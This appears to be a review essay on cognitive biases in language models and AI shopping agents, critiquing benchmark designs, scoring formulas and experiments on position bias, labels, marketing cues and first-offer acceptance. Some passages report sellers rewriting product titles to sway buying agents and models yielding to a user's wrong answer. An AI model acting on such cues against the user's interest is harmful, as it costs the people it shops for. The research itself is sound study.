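The direction of a human bias can depend on how researchers set up the experiment. In prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between risky options, Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people give small probabilities too much weight, which helps to explain why they buy lottery tickets. Their evidence came from written descriptions of gambles. In Horowitz and Plonsky's games, where people learned the odds from feedback, they acted as if they gave rare events too little weight. Anyone who tested a model in one of these settings and compared it with people in the other would call a human-like model inverted. Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, where they argue that studies of models often use one particular kind of set-up from psychology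 and that this choice affects how people perform.

Borrowing human results from earlier research works better for survey wording. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found that models lean towards answering "no". It tested no people, but "inverted" is still a reasonable label because people's tendency to agree is well established and the models answered ordinary survey-style questions.

Test items can also fail to measure the bias they are named for. The highest average in the battery by Malberg and colleagues, +0.54, was for information bias, the habit of asking for information that could not change the decision. In the control prompt, the model rates its confidence about going ahead with a plan, and in the treatment prompt, it rates its need for more information. High answers to both count as bias, but a sensible manager can be confident in a plan and still want to know more. And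 because the two prompts contain different questions, the gap between the answers is not the effect of an irrelevant detail.

The formula for the loss aversion items allows a good choice to be counted as bias. The model chooses between a sure gain and a coin flip that either wins more than twice that amount or loses that amount. Malberg and colleagues describe the coin flip as more profitable on average, but that is true only if it wins more than three times the sure gain. If the sure gain is $100 and the coin flip wins $250 or loses $100, the flip is worth $75 on average. A model that takes the sure $100 has chosen well, yet the test would count this as loss aversion. The finished tests may use larger payoffs, however.

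### Forty-five models and five levels of detail

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested fewer biases on more models. Besides anchoring, framing and loss aversion, which they call prospect theory bias, they covered five others:

- availability, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind
- confirmation, favouring evidence for what one already believes
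- interpretation, reading a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous event
- overattribution, explaining behaviour by character when circumstances could explain it
- representativeness, judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype

The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 templates, which they filled from word lists rather than with a model. Each template had 25 versions, each used at five levels of prompt detail, so every model answered 27,500 prompts. The 45 models ranged from tiny open-weight ones to GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2025 or earlier. Twenty of them answered the whole set at several randomness settings, bringing the total to more than 2.8 million responses. That many responses make the averages very steady, but the responses all come from 220 basic situations and cover a much narrower range of decisions than the total suggests.

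The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 per cent for o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen models in the test. These figures are not comparable with the scores of Malberg and colleagues, because Knipper and colleagues had no control prompts and only counted the answers that their key marks as biased. A weak model that chose almost at random would therefore pick many "biased" answers even if nothing had swayed it.

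The answer key is also debatable in places. One question describes an electrician and a therapist, and the model has to say which is which. One wears overalls and boots, the other smart trousers and a shirt. Picking the smartly dressed person as the therapist counts as representativeness bias, because the key treats both as equally likely. But clothes are some evidence of a person's job, so this guess would often be right. Representativeness was one of the biases models showed most often.

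Larger models gave fewer biased answers, up to a point. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell from 57 per cent in the smallest model to 31 per cent in the model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and was also 31 per cent in the model with 72 billion. Because there were no control prompts, the improvement could mean either that larger models resist bias better or just that they understand the questions better.

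More detailed prompts reduced some biases and made one clearly worse. Availability bias appeared in 28 per cent of answers to the shortest prompts, but only 13 per cent when the prompt added context, broke the task into steps and described a good answer. Overattribution rose from 33 per cent with the shortest prompts to 48 per cent at the third level of detail. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra detail drew attention to the misleading part of the story.

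They also report that models trained to reason at length were less affected by framing than others of similar size, but found no comparable gain on the other biases. Yet in their own figures, at least one reasoning model, Qwen's QwQ-32B, gave fewer biased answers on all eight biases than the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. For framing, the rate was 18 per cent for QwQ-32B and 40 per cent for Qwen2.5.

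### Human-like preferences, rational beliefs

Averaging over many biases can hide opposite trends. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) separated six questions about preferences, such as how much risk to accept, from ten about beliefs, such as how likely something is. They tested three models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta: a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. All twelve are now several generations old.

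Bini and colleagues asked every model each question 100 times and sorted the answers into three groups. Rational answers follow standard economic theory, human-like answers are the irrational ones that most people gave in earlier experiments, and "other" covers the rest. For preferences, the rational standard is expected utility theory, in which a person weights the value to them of each possible final outcome by its probability.

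One of the preference questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky and has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a coin flip for either another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin flip to lose either $1,000 or nothing.

| | Sure option | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| **Start with $1,000, then gain** | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |
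| **Start with $2,000, then lose** | $1,500 | $2,000 or $1,000 |

The final amounts are the same in both parts, so someone who cares only about final outcomes should make the same choice twice. Most people take the sure gain in the first part but gamble to avoid the sure loss in the second. Bini and colleagues labeled a model "human-like" if it did the same and "rational" if it took the sure option both times. Gambling both times is just as consistent, but they labeled it "other" because their standard of rationality assumes a dislike of risk. Few answers from the large models fell into that group.

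The table shows how many questions of each kind the four large models answered in the stated way more than half the time.

| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Among the older models, Claude 2 was mostly human-like on only one of the six preference questions, and Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on only two of the ten belief questions. More advanced models had more human-like preferences and less human-like beliefs. Larger models differed from smaller ones in similar ways, although the increase in human-like preferences could have been due to chance.

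There are only six preference questions, and the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus differ by one question. The questions are also famous, and textbooks print puzzles about beliefs with the correct solution but puzzles about preferences with what most people chose. A model that had learned its textbooks better would therefore produce this pattern.

Bini and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence in a forecasting task, because they generated the numbers themselves. The task, adapted from an experiment with people, uses a series in which each value keeps a fixed share of the previous one and adds a random shock:

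*next value = ρ × current value + random shock*

The share ρ ranged from 0 to 1. The model saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next two, then saw one more value and forecast again, for five rounds. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast for the next value is 10, but someone who believes ρ is 0.5 would forecast 25. Researchers can therefore infer from the forecasts how persistent a forecaster believes the series to be.

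People forecasting a time series overestimate its persistence, most of all when persistence is low and the series is mostly noise. Bini and colleagues found the same mistake in three smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o (which they treat as the smaller version of GPT-4). The three larger models came close to the true values, but like people, they overestimated persistence when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling the larger models what kind of process produced the series made their next-step forecasts worse, whereas the same information had made no difference to people.

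A test of preferences with real share prices fits the other half of the pattern. The models saw charts for 1,000 shares and decided how much to invest in each. Earlier research found that people's investments were influenced by how strongly the eye-catching parts of a chart drew their attention. This influence was stronger in the larger models, although the difference for OpenAI's models was not significant on one of the two measures.

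Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more like those of the people who judge its answers, while more data and computing power help it find statistical truths. They did not test either explanation. The distinction between preferences and statistical accuracy is still useful, because a model can estimate risks well and yet treat an equivalent gain and loss differently in its decisions.

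### Does more reasoning reduce bias?

Many psychologists explain biases such as anchoring as products of fast, intuitive thinking that slower reasoning can correct. If the same were true of models, more reasoning before the answer should mean less bias. Kraishan tested this with 30 of the vignettes by Malberg and colleagues, five each on anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (the tendency to stick with a failing decision because it was one's own).

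The seven models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, and a reasoning and an ordinary version of Qwen3. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with its ordinary counterpart, and compared GPT-5.1 with its reasoning on and off. Each model answered every prompt ten times at each setting, which came to 12,350 calls.

Kraishan asked the reasoning models to stay within 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). The limits had little effect. Claude averaged between 437 and 620 tokens, GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used. The results don't cover reasoning much longer than about 3,400 tokens.

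Within that range, reasoning did not reduce bias. Reasoning models showed biases 0.031 larger on average than their counterparts did, a difference small enough to be chance, and no model became reliably less biased when it reasoned for longer. This seems to conflict with the advantage that Knipper and colleagues found for framing, but they counted biased answers, while Kraishan measured the shift between two prompts.

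The more surprising result was the direction of the biases.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | Kraishan's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | Human direction |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | Absent |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | Leans the other way |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | Leans the other way |
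| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | Reversed |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | Leans the other way |

Anchoring was positive in all seven models. On a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, a score of 0.163 means the anchor moved the average answer by about 16 percentage points. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment were negative in all seven. But with only five items per bias, one unusual vignette can change an average greatly. Once Kraishan allowed for this, only the framing reversal was statistically reliable.

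Kraishan also tested an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. It reduced anchoring on all five items, but the average reduction was only 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points on the same scale, and fell just short of statistical significance.

### Overcorrection or a scoring problem?

Kraishan suggests that training may have made the models overcorrect for human biases. Developers reward answers that sound rational, so a model might learn to avoid familiar human errors and end up making the opposite ones. This is possible, but the individual items give reasons to doubt it.

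A negative score for loss aversion may not reflect a bias. In these items, the sure gain and the gamble swap places between the control and treatment prompts. A model that prefers the gamble both times therefore moves from one end of the answer scale to the other and gets a score far from zero, even though its preference hasn't changed. The gamble is the better choice if it is worth more on average, and Kraishan notes that someone who maximised average winnings would produce the same result.

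The framing result is harder to explain as overcorrection. On a 7-point scale, a score of −0.336 is a shift of two points. In the supplier example, the models would have to rate the firm with 15 per cent late deliveries two points higher than the firm with 85 per cent on time. A model that had learned to recognise and ignore framing should give both the same rating. The older models that Malberg and colleagues tested on similar items clearly leaned in the human direction.

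A difference between the two scoring formulas could explain the change. Both multiply the shift by *k*, the number that records the human direction. But Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, while Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer, so the sign of *k* has to be reversed when switching formulas. Kraishan reports applying the benchmark's *k* "as specified" and says that positive scores mean the human direction. These statements cannot both be true if *k* kept its original sign, because an ordinary human-like framing effect would then come out negative.

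Suppose a model rates the supplier 5 under the positive description and 3 under the negative one, as people might. Malberg and colleagues would use *k* = +1, because 5 − 3 is positive. With the same *k*, Kraishan's formula gives (3 − 5) / 6 = −0.33, almost exactly the reported average.

This error is possible but not established. It would also have to leave anchoring positive while turning the other biases negative. That could happen because Malberg and colleagues' full formula can measure how far each answer lies from a reference value, such as the anchor. When it does, *k* no longer indicates whether the answers should rise or fall. Kraishan published the scoring code and data, so other researchers can check the sign of *k* for the five framing items.

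Until somebody does, the four reversals are weak evidence that models have inverted biases. The result on reasoning is safer because it rests mainly on the size of the shifts, which a wrong sign would not change. But a wrong sign would reverse the meaning of a smaller finding, that the scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 became slightly more negative with more reasoning. Kraishan reads this as a drift away from the human direction, but it would instead be a drift towards stronger human biases.

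### When the model has seen the test before

If a model answers a classic problem from memory, as GPT-3 may have done, a good score is weak evidence of how it handles an unfamiliar decision. Avena, Bet and Busoni (June 2026) tested this in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* with probability puzzles, which have checkable answers. They used models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, each with and without extended reasoning.

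The models were nearly perfect on most of the well-known paradoxes. When Avena and colleagues changed the story but kept the mathematics the same, performance fell by more than 20 per cent on average, with the largest drops in models without extended reasoning. Some of the stronger models still recognised the original puzzle, so the effect of unfamiliarity may be larger.

Memory can also mislead, as in a variant of the Monty Hall problem, where switching doors wins two times in three. In the variant, one door hides a car, another an ordinary sheep, and the third a "golden" sheep that is worth more to the contestant than the car. The host cannot tell the sheep apart. From the two doors the contestant did not pick, the host opens one that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do. The contestant sees the ordinary sheep and must decide whether to switch.

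Imagine six games in which the contestant picks each door twice:

| First choice | What the host reveals in two games | Games that show an ordinary sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | Ordinary sheep both times | 2 |
| Ordinary sheep | Golden sheep both times | 0 |
| Car | Each sheep once | 1 |

The host reveals an ordinary sheep in three of the six games. In two of those three, the contestant already has the golden sheep, so staying wins two times in three. Several models gave the famous answer, "switch". This error is systematic, but humans usually make a different one, thinking that switching makes no difference.

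Avena and colleagues also compared 50 textbook exercises with 20 puzzles chosen or written because intuition misleads people on them. The models averaged 96 per cent on the exercises and 59 per cent on the puzzles. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84 per cent on the puzzles. No people took the test, so these scores don't show whether the models made these mistakes more or less often than people would. Twenty puzzles also don't support the broad conclusion that models "are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners", especially as Avena and colleagues acknowledge the models' recent results in research mathematics.

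Their last test resembles anchoring more closely. They added a wrong answer to each puzzle and presented it as the user's opinion. The wrong answer lowered performance by 11 per cent on its own, by 7 per cent with an invented justification, and by 34 per cent with a justification taken from another model's real mistake. Extended reasoning gave no clear protection. Agents that read one another's work could pass on errors in this way.

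Knowing an experiment can also make a model look more biased, because the model may reproduce what participants typically did. Bini and colleagues found something similar when they tried to remove biases by giving models a summary of prospect theory and telling them, as rational investors, to avoid the mistakes it describes. On three questions about prospect theory, rational answers fell by about 29 per cent and human-like answers rose by about 20 per cent. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Another explanation is that the models learned from the summary which answers are typical in the experiment, and followed that description more than the warning.

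Giving the models a role in the prompt had a much smaller effect. On the preference questions, asking them to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 per cent, and asking them to act as ordinary retail investors lowered it by 3.9 per cent. Neither role created or removed the general pattern.

Refusals and unusable answers can also distort the results. The models sometimes declined to make a forecast, so Bini and colleagues had to instruct them to always give a number. In the battery by Malberg and colleagues, the smallest Llama model failed to choose an option in a third of the tests, which may explain why its bias appeared low. If a model refuses more often under treatment than under control, the two sets of answers cover different problems, and any difference between them may have nothing to do with bias.

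### What remains when the items are new

The human-like errors in forecasting cannot come from memory, because Bini and colleagues generated each series for the test. Anchoring also persists in unfamiliar settings. The effect was positive in nineteen of the twenty models that Malberg and colleagues tested on generated management scenarios, and in all seven of the newer models that Kraishan tested. However, a model may have good reason to treat the number in a new item as a hint, as with the 87 per cent in the allocation test.

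Models also show biases on more technical tasks. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) started from sixteen hand-written software engineering tasks covering eight biases, each task with an unbiased counterpart, and generated new variants from them. Depending on the bias, the models gave biased answers in 5.9 to 35 per cent of cases. Memorised textbook puzzles are unlikely to explain these errors, since the tasks concern ordinary decisions about software.

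The size of a bias varies more than whether it appears at all. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1, on nine biases from the battery by Malberg and colleagues. The models were given each problem on its own, after a neutral message from a user, and after a user message that showed a bias.

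Even the neutral message changed the average size of the shift, which rose in seven models, by as much as a quarter in the smaller Llama 3.1, and fell by about a quarter in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user's message showed a particular bias, such as anchoring, that bias changed no more in the model than its other biases did. In five of the eight models, a biased message led to smaller shifts than a neutral one.

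Weerasekara and colleagues interpret the larger shifts after a neutral message as stronger bias. But they measured the size of the shifts without their direction and used one answer per prompt, so some of the increase could be the kind of noise that gave the random program its high score. Either way, a score from a single isolated question poorly predicts how the same model will answer in the middle of a conversation, where an agent makes most of its decisions.

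## Experiments with agents that shop

In a shopping experiment, an agent buys one product from a web page or list while researchers vary what it sees. There is no single correct choice, because reasonable people prefer different products. But moving a product on the page doesn't make it better, so if the move changes how often the agent buys it, the agent has a position bias, meaning a preference for an option because of where it appears.

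### A shop with random shelves

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and a request to choose a product suitable for a typical person. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025.

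For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products' positions and randomly changing their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also gave random products one of three labels: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement) or a warning that only a few remained. Because the positions and labels are random, good products are no more likely than bad ones to be in the top row. If products in that row sell more over thousands of pages, their position must be the reason.

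Since everything changes at once, separating the effects takes a statistical model. Allouah and colleagues used the conditional logit, a standard tool in economics, which gives each product on the page a score:

*score = product's own appeal + position + labels + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(reviews)*

The probability that the agent buys a product is *e* raised to that product's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best reproduce the agent's choices. Each of the three agents made nearly 4,000 choices.

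A weight is easiest to read as a change in odds. For Claude, the "Overall Pick" label has a weight of 1.060, so it multiplies the odds of a purchase by *e* to the power 1.060, or 2.89. A product that Claude buys 10 per cent of the time has odds of 10 to 90, or 0.111. The label raises the odds to 0.321, which is a probability of 0.321 / 1.321, or 24.3 per cent.

### Each model has its own favourite spot

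The shares below follow from the published position weights and show how purchases would divide if all eight products were identical. Without a position bias, each position would get 12.5 per cent and the bottom row 50 per cent.

| Model | Top row, 1st | Top row, 2nd | Top row, 3rd | Top row, 4th | Whole bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
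| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 41% |

All three models are more likely to choose products in the top row, but the best position within that row varies by model. The top left corner is by far the best position for GPT-4.1 but slightly worse than average for Claude. A seller therefore cannot buy a single position that is best for every agent.

The preferences can also change when a company updates its model. An earlier preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row. Even after the official release, Gemini's preference for the top row grew between August and September 2025, while Claude's and GPT-4.1's preferences stayed about the same.

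Agents still favored certain positions when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain text list, so misreading the screenshot is not the main cause. Claude's odds of buying the first product were 7.5 times its odds of buying an identical product in last place, and GPT-4.1's were 2.9 times. Gemini's odds were highest for the product in third place, at twice those for the last. Later training experiments look for the cause inside the models.

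Real shops often list better products first, so an agent might reasonably treat a high position as a sign of quality. To rule this out, the researchers told the agents to ignore position and judge only by the description, price, ratings, reviews and labels. The table gives the odds of buying a product in the top row, relative to the same product in the bottom row.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | "Ignore position" | "Ignore position", and the user is price sensitive |
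|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The instruction did not remove the position effect in any of the three models. Allouah and colleagues report no significant change for Claude and GPT-4.1, although their margins of error suggest that the drop for Claude was real. Adding that the user was price sensitive did more, because it made price weigh three to six times as much and so gave position less influence on the choice. Shoppers who use an agent are better off telling it what they want than warning it about its biases.

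### Labels, prices and ratings

The shop's endorsement, "Overall Pick", raised a product's share from 10 per cent to 20 per cent with GPT-4.1, 24 per cent with Claude and 43 per cent with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8 and 9 per cent. The low-stock warning had no clear effect with Claude or GPT-4.1 and slightly reduced the share with Gemini.

All three agents preferred cheaper products with higher ratings and more reviews, as a sensible shopper would. A product with a 10 per cent share rose to between 15 and 20 per cent when its rating increased by 0.1. Allouah and colleagues note that the agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to earlier estimates for human shoppers.

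Agents that are sensitive to price and ratings on average can still miss an obviously better offer. A separate test used eight listings that were identical except that one was 1 per cent cheaper. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose the cheaper listing 64 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for random choice. GPT-4.1 failed 9 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never. When one listing instead had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29 per cent of trials and GPT-4o in 72 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. Some agents identified the better offer but still rejected it, explaining that the difference might be a display error or that they preferred the "standard" price.

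Sellers can use these habits. Allouah and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite one product's title in each category without inventing features. The new titles raised the product's share by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but one mousepad gained 22 points.

A later version of the study, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, tests the newer models Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro. Position effects still differ between models, the "Sponsored" label still lowers sales, and the shop's endorsement still raises them. These models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026.

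### What a marketing sentence is worth in money

If two marketing sentences each make an agent choose a product every time, the choice rate cannot show which is stronger. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) instead measures how much extra the agent will pay for the product when each sentence is present.

Their agent chooses between two products with the same price, rating and specifications, but one product's description has an extra sentence. The researchers then raise that product's price in steps, up to 26 per cent. The sentence's price-equivalent is the premium at which the agent chooses the product half the time. Each product has the extra sentence equally often and appears first equally often, so that neither the product nor its position biases the result.

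Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent chooses the product 56 per cent of the time at a 12 per cent premium and 20 per cent of the time at an 18 per cent premium. The choice rate falls 36 points as the premium rises by 6, and it needs to fall only 6 points to reach 50 per cent. Linear interpolation gives a price-equivalent of 12 + 6 × (6 / 36), or 13 per cent. On headphones that cost $130, the sentence would offset a price rise of about $17.

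GPT-4o's real result for a best-seller claim was almost the same, at 12.9 per cent. The table gives its results for five sentences about headphones.

| Sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
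| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% |

At equal prices, a serial number seemed as persuasive to GPT-4o as a best-seller claim, but the model stopped choosing the product with the serial number once it cost a few dollars more. Expert recommendations worked only when the expertise was relevant to the product. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth 1.9 per cent and one from coffee experts was worth 21.6 per cent.

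A high price-equivalent does not always indicate bias. If 10,000 customers really chose a product, that is some evidence of quality, and paying more for it can be sensible. The last sentence in the table tests only framing, because the rival product's description gave the same fact in negative terms (one buyer in ten returns it).

Its price-equivalent, however, depends on both a sentence's effect on the agent's choice and the agent's sensitivity to price. With the two framed sentences on the page, GPT-4o reacted to each extra per cent in price only about a tenth as strongly as it did with no added sentences. The 22.3 per cent figure therefore partly reflects lower sensitivity to price.

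Amazon's small Nova Micro is an extreme case. It mostly kept choosing the best-seller even at more than double the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44 per cent of the time when their prices differed by 10 per cent. Because it hardly reacts to price, its huge price-equivalent is weak evidence of the sentence's effect.

Other models were swayed by different cues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pay less than 2 per cent more for either the best-seller claim or the expert recommendation. Llama 3.3 70B would pay 14 per cent more for the expert recommendation and nothing extra for the better framing. Jev, a 2026 model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text, gave little weight to a claim of 10,000 customers, but would pay 15.4 per cent more for a product described as the number one seller with 100,000 customers.

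Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kraishan also tested, showed a framing effect in the same direction as humans do. At equal prices, it chose the product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" 74 per cent of the time. This makes it more likely that the reversed framing effect Kraishan found in newer models came from the scoring, although comparing two wordings side by side is a different task from rating one at a time.

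Buecheler and colleagues conclude that agents respond selectively and differently from people, mainly because low stock, a classic sales tactic, has so little effect on them. The evidence that agents respond selectively is strong for the models they tested. Since no people took part, the claim that agents differ from people rests on the persuasion literature and on a single sentence about stock.

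The same method can express the value of a position in terms of price. With two identical products, being listed first was worth 1.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 1.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14.0 for GPT-4o mini and over 80 for Nova Micro. The weights from the mock shop give a far higher figure for Claude Sonnet 4. A place in the top row has a weight of 1.224 and the logarithm of price a weight of −1.623, so a product in the top row could cost 2.13 times as much (*e* to the power 1.224 / 1.623) and sell as well as it did in the bottom row.

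These figures come from different models and layouts, and they also depend on the products. Even a small price difference can determine which of two otherwise identical listings an agent picks, but price has less influence when eight products differ in brand, rating and description, so it takes a larger price change to cancel the effect of position. The figure of 2.13 is also partly extrapolation, because most of the price changes in the mock shop were smaller than a doubling.

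### Taking the first offer

When an agent negotiates with sellers, the order in which offers arrive may also matter. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay.

The position of a business in the search results had little effect on which business the leading models chose. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally among three identical businesses. The small Qwen3-4B, however, picked the third one listed 57 per cent of the time for restaurants and 67 per cent for contractors.

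The order of the offers mattered far more. Every model favoured the first offer, accepting it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted it in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but such ratios become very large when the third offer is almost never accepted. When choosing contractors, GPT-4.1 accepted the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. Percentages like these suggest that each model made only about fifteen purchases in each market, so small differences between models mean little.

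Bansal and colleagues call this anchoring, but they also describe the agents as settling for the first acceptable offer. The second description fits better, because the agents mostly seem to have stopped before comparing offers. If the offers are as alike as the businesses in the search test, the customer loses nothing by taking the first one. The habit harms the customer when a better offer is on its way, because a seller then gains more from replying quickly than from lowering the price.

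Another experiment in the same market suggests that customers do lose out. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the value customers got from their purchases, minus the price, fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor offer, but they did not test this explanation separately.

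### People and agents with the same products

Unlike these experiments, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) included human participants, so it provides the best evidence on whether shopping agents amplify human biases. The study's software changes web pages before an agent sees them. The agent has two similar products open in separate browser tabs, can click and scroll, and must put one of the products in the basket.

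The pages were unchanged in a third of the trials, and in the rest one of the products carried a nudge, a short text meant to influence the choice. The ten nudges included a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter, a best-seller claim, "limited edition" and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". With 50 pairs of products, this gave 1,500 trials for each of 17 models. Thirty people recruited through Prolific covered the same 1,500 trials, making 50 choices each on a simple two-choice screen instead of full web pages.

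The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance of choosing a product. A negative number means the feature made the choice less likely.

| | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
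| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 |

Agents and people differ most clearly in how they respond to ratings. Fifteen of the seventeen models chose the higher-rated product at least 20 percentage points more often, compared with 5 points for people. Preferring a higher rating is not a bias in itself, but the agents seem to follow an almost all-or-nothing rule. In a follow-up test, larger gaps in rating or price affected their choices little more than small ones did. A difference between 4.4 and 4.5 stars that a person might ignore may decide an agent's choice.

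Cherep and colleagues say that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure, often by a factor of three to ten or more. Their table does not support this for nudges. Eight models responded more strongly than people, including Claude Sonnet 4 at nearly four times the human effect, but the other nine responded less strongly. The ratios for order, rating and price are also unreliable, because the human effects were too small to distinguish from chance and dividing by a number that could be close to zero can produce almost any ratio.

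The most dramatic results come from trials with matched products. When Cherep and colleagues gave both products the same rating, Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper one rose from 30 points to 93. When they also matched the prices, the effect of a nudge on GPT-5 rose from 13 points to 53, and twelve of the models favoured the product they had viewed second. The agents appear to work through a list of criteria, so a nudge or a position matters most when the products don't differ on anything more important. People might do the same, but they were not tested on matched products.

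Instructions reduced the effect of nudges more than they reduced the effect of a product's position in the mock shop. In six models, a note that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of nudges, though price and ratings still affected the agents' choices. Instructions may work better on nudges because a nudge is text that the agent can identify and discount, while position is never written down.

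### How the effects compare with those in human shoppers

**Order.** People also inspect and buy more from the top of a list. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with field data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents searched more widely than people did. They were also less likely to inspect products lower down, though this effect was weaker than in people. They inspected products in the middle of the list least, which the human shoppers did not do. This would be a novel bias if people shown the same pages did not have it.

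Cherep and colleagues found no reliable order effect in the final choice between two products, either in people or in most models. But GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product 89 percentage points more often. This is an amplified bias if the 4-point difference measured in people is real, and a novel one if it is not. The agents' preference for the top row in the mock shop is in the same direction as the human preference, but it is unknown which is stronger. Their preference for the first offer cannot be classified because no one has measured it in people in the same market.

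Endorsements are the best candidate for an amplified bias. In the experiment by Cherep and colleagues, the Wirecutter recommendation accounted for most of people's response to nudges and was also the most effective nudge for the agents. For nudges as a whole, the effect was larger than in people in about half the models, close to the human size in several others and near zero in a few. "Overall Pick" also affects agents in the direction that earlier research found in people, but there is no human baseline for comparing the strength of that effect or of the penalty for "Sponsored".

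**Scarcity.** Low-stock warnings had little or no effect on most agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the product with the warning, choosing it only 19 per cent of the time when prices were equal. Compared with people in the persuasion literature, most models seem to lack the bias and Claude seems to invert it. But the people in the experiment by Cherep and colleagues hardly reacted to any nudges except Wirecutter's, including two about scarcity. Shoppers may have learned to ignore such warnings after seeing hundreds of them, in which case the agents would resemble people. Classifying the bias requires testing people and agents with the same warning.

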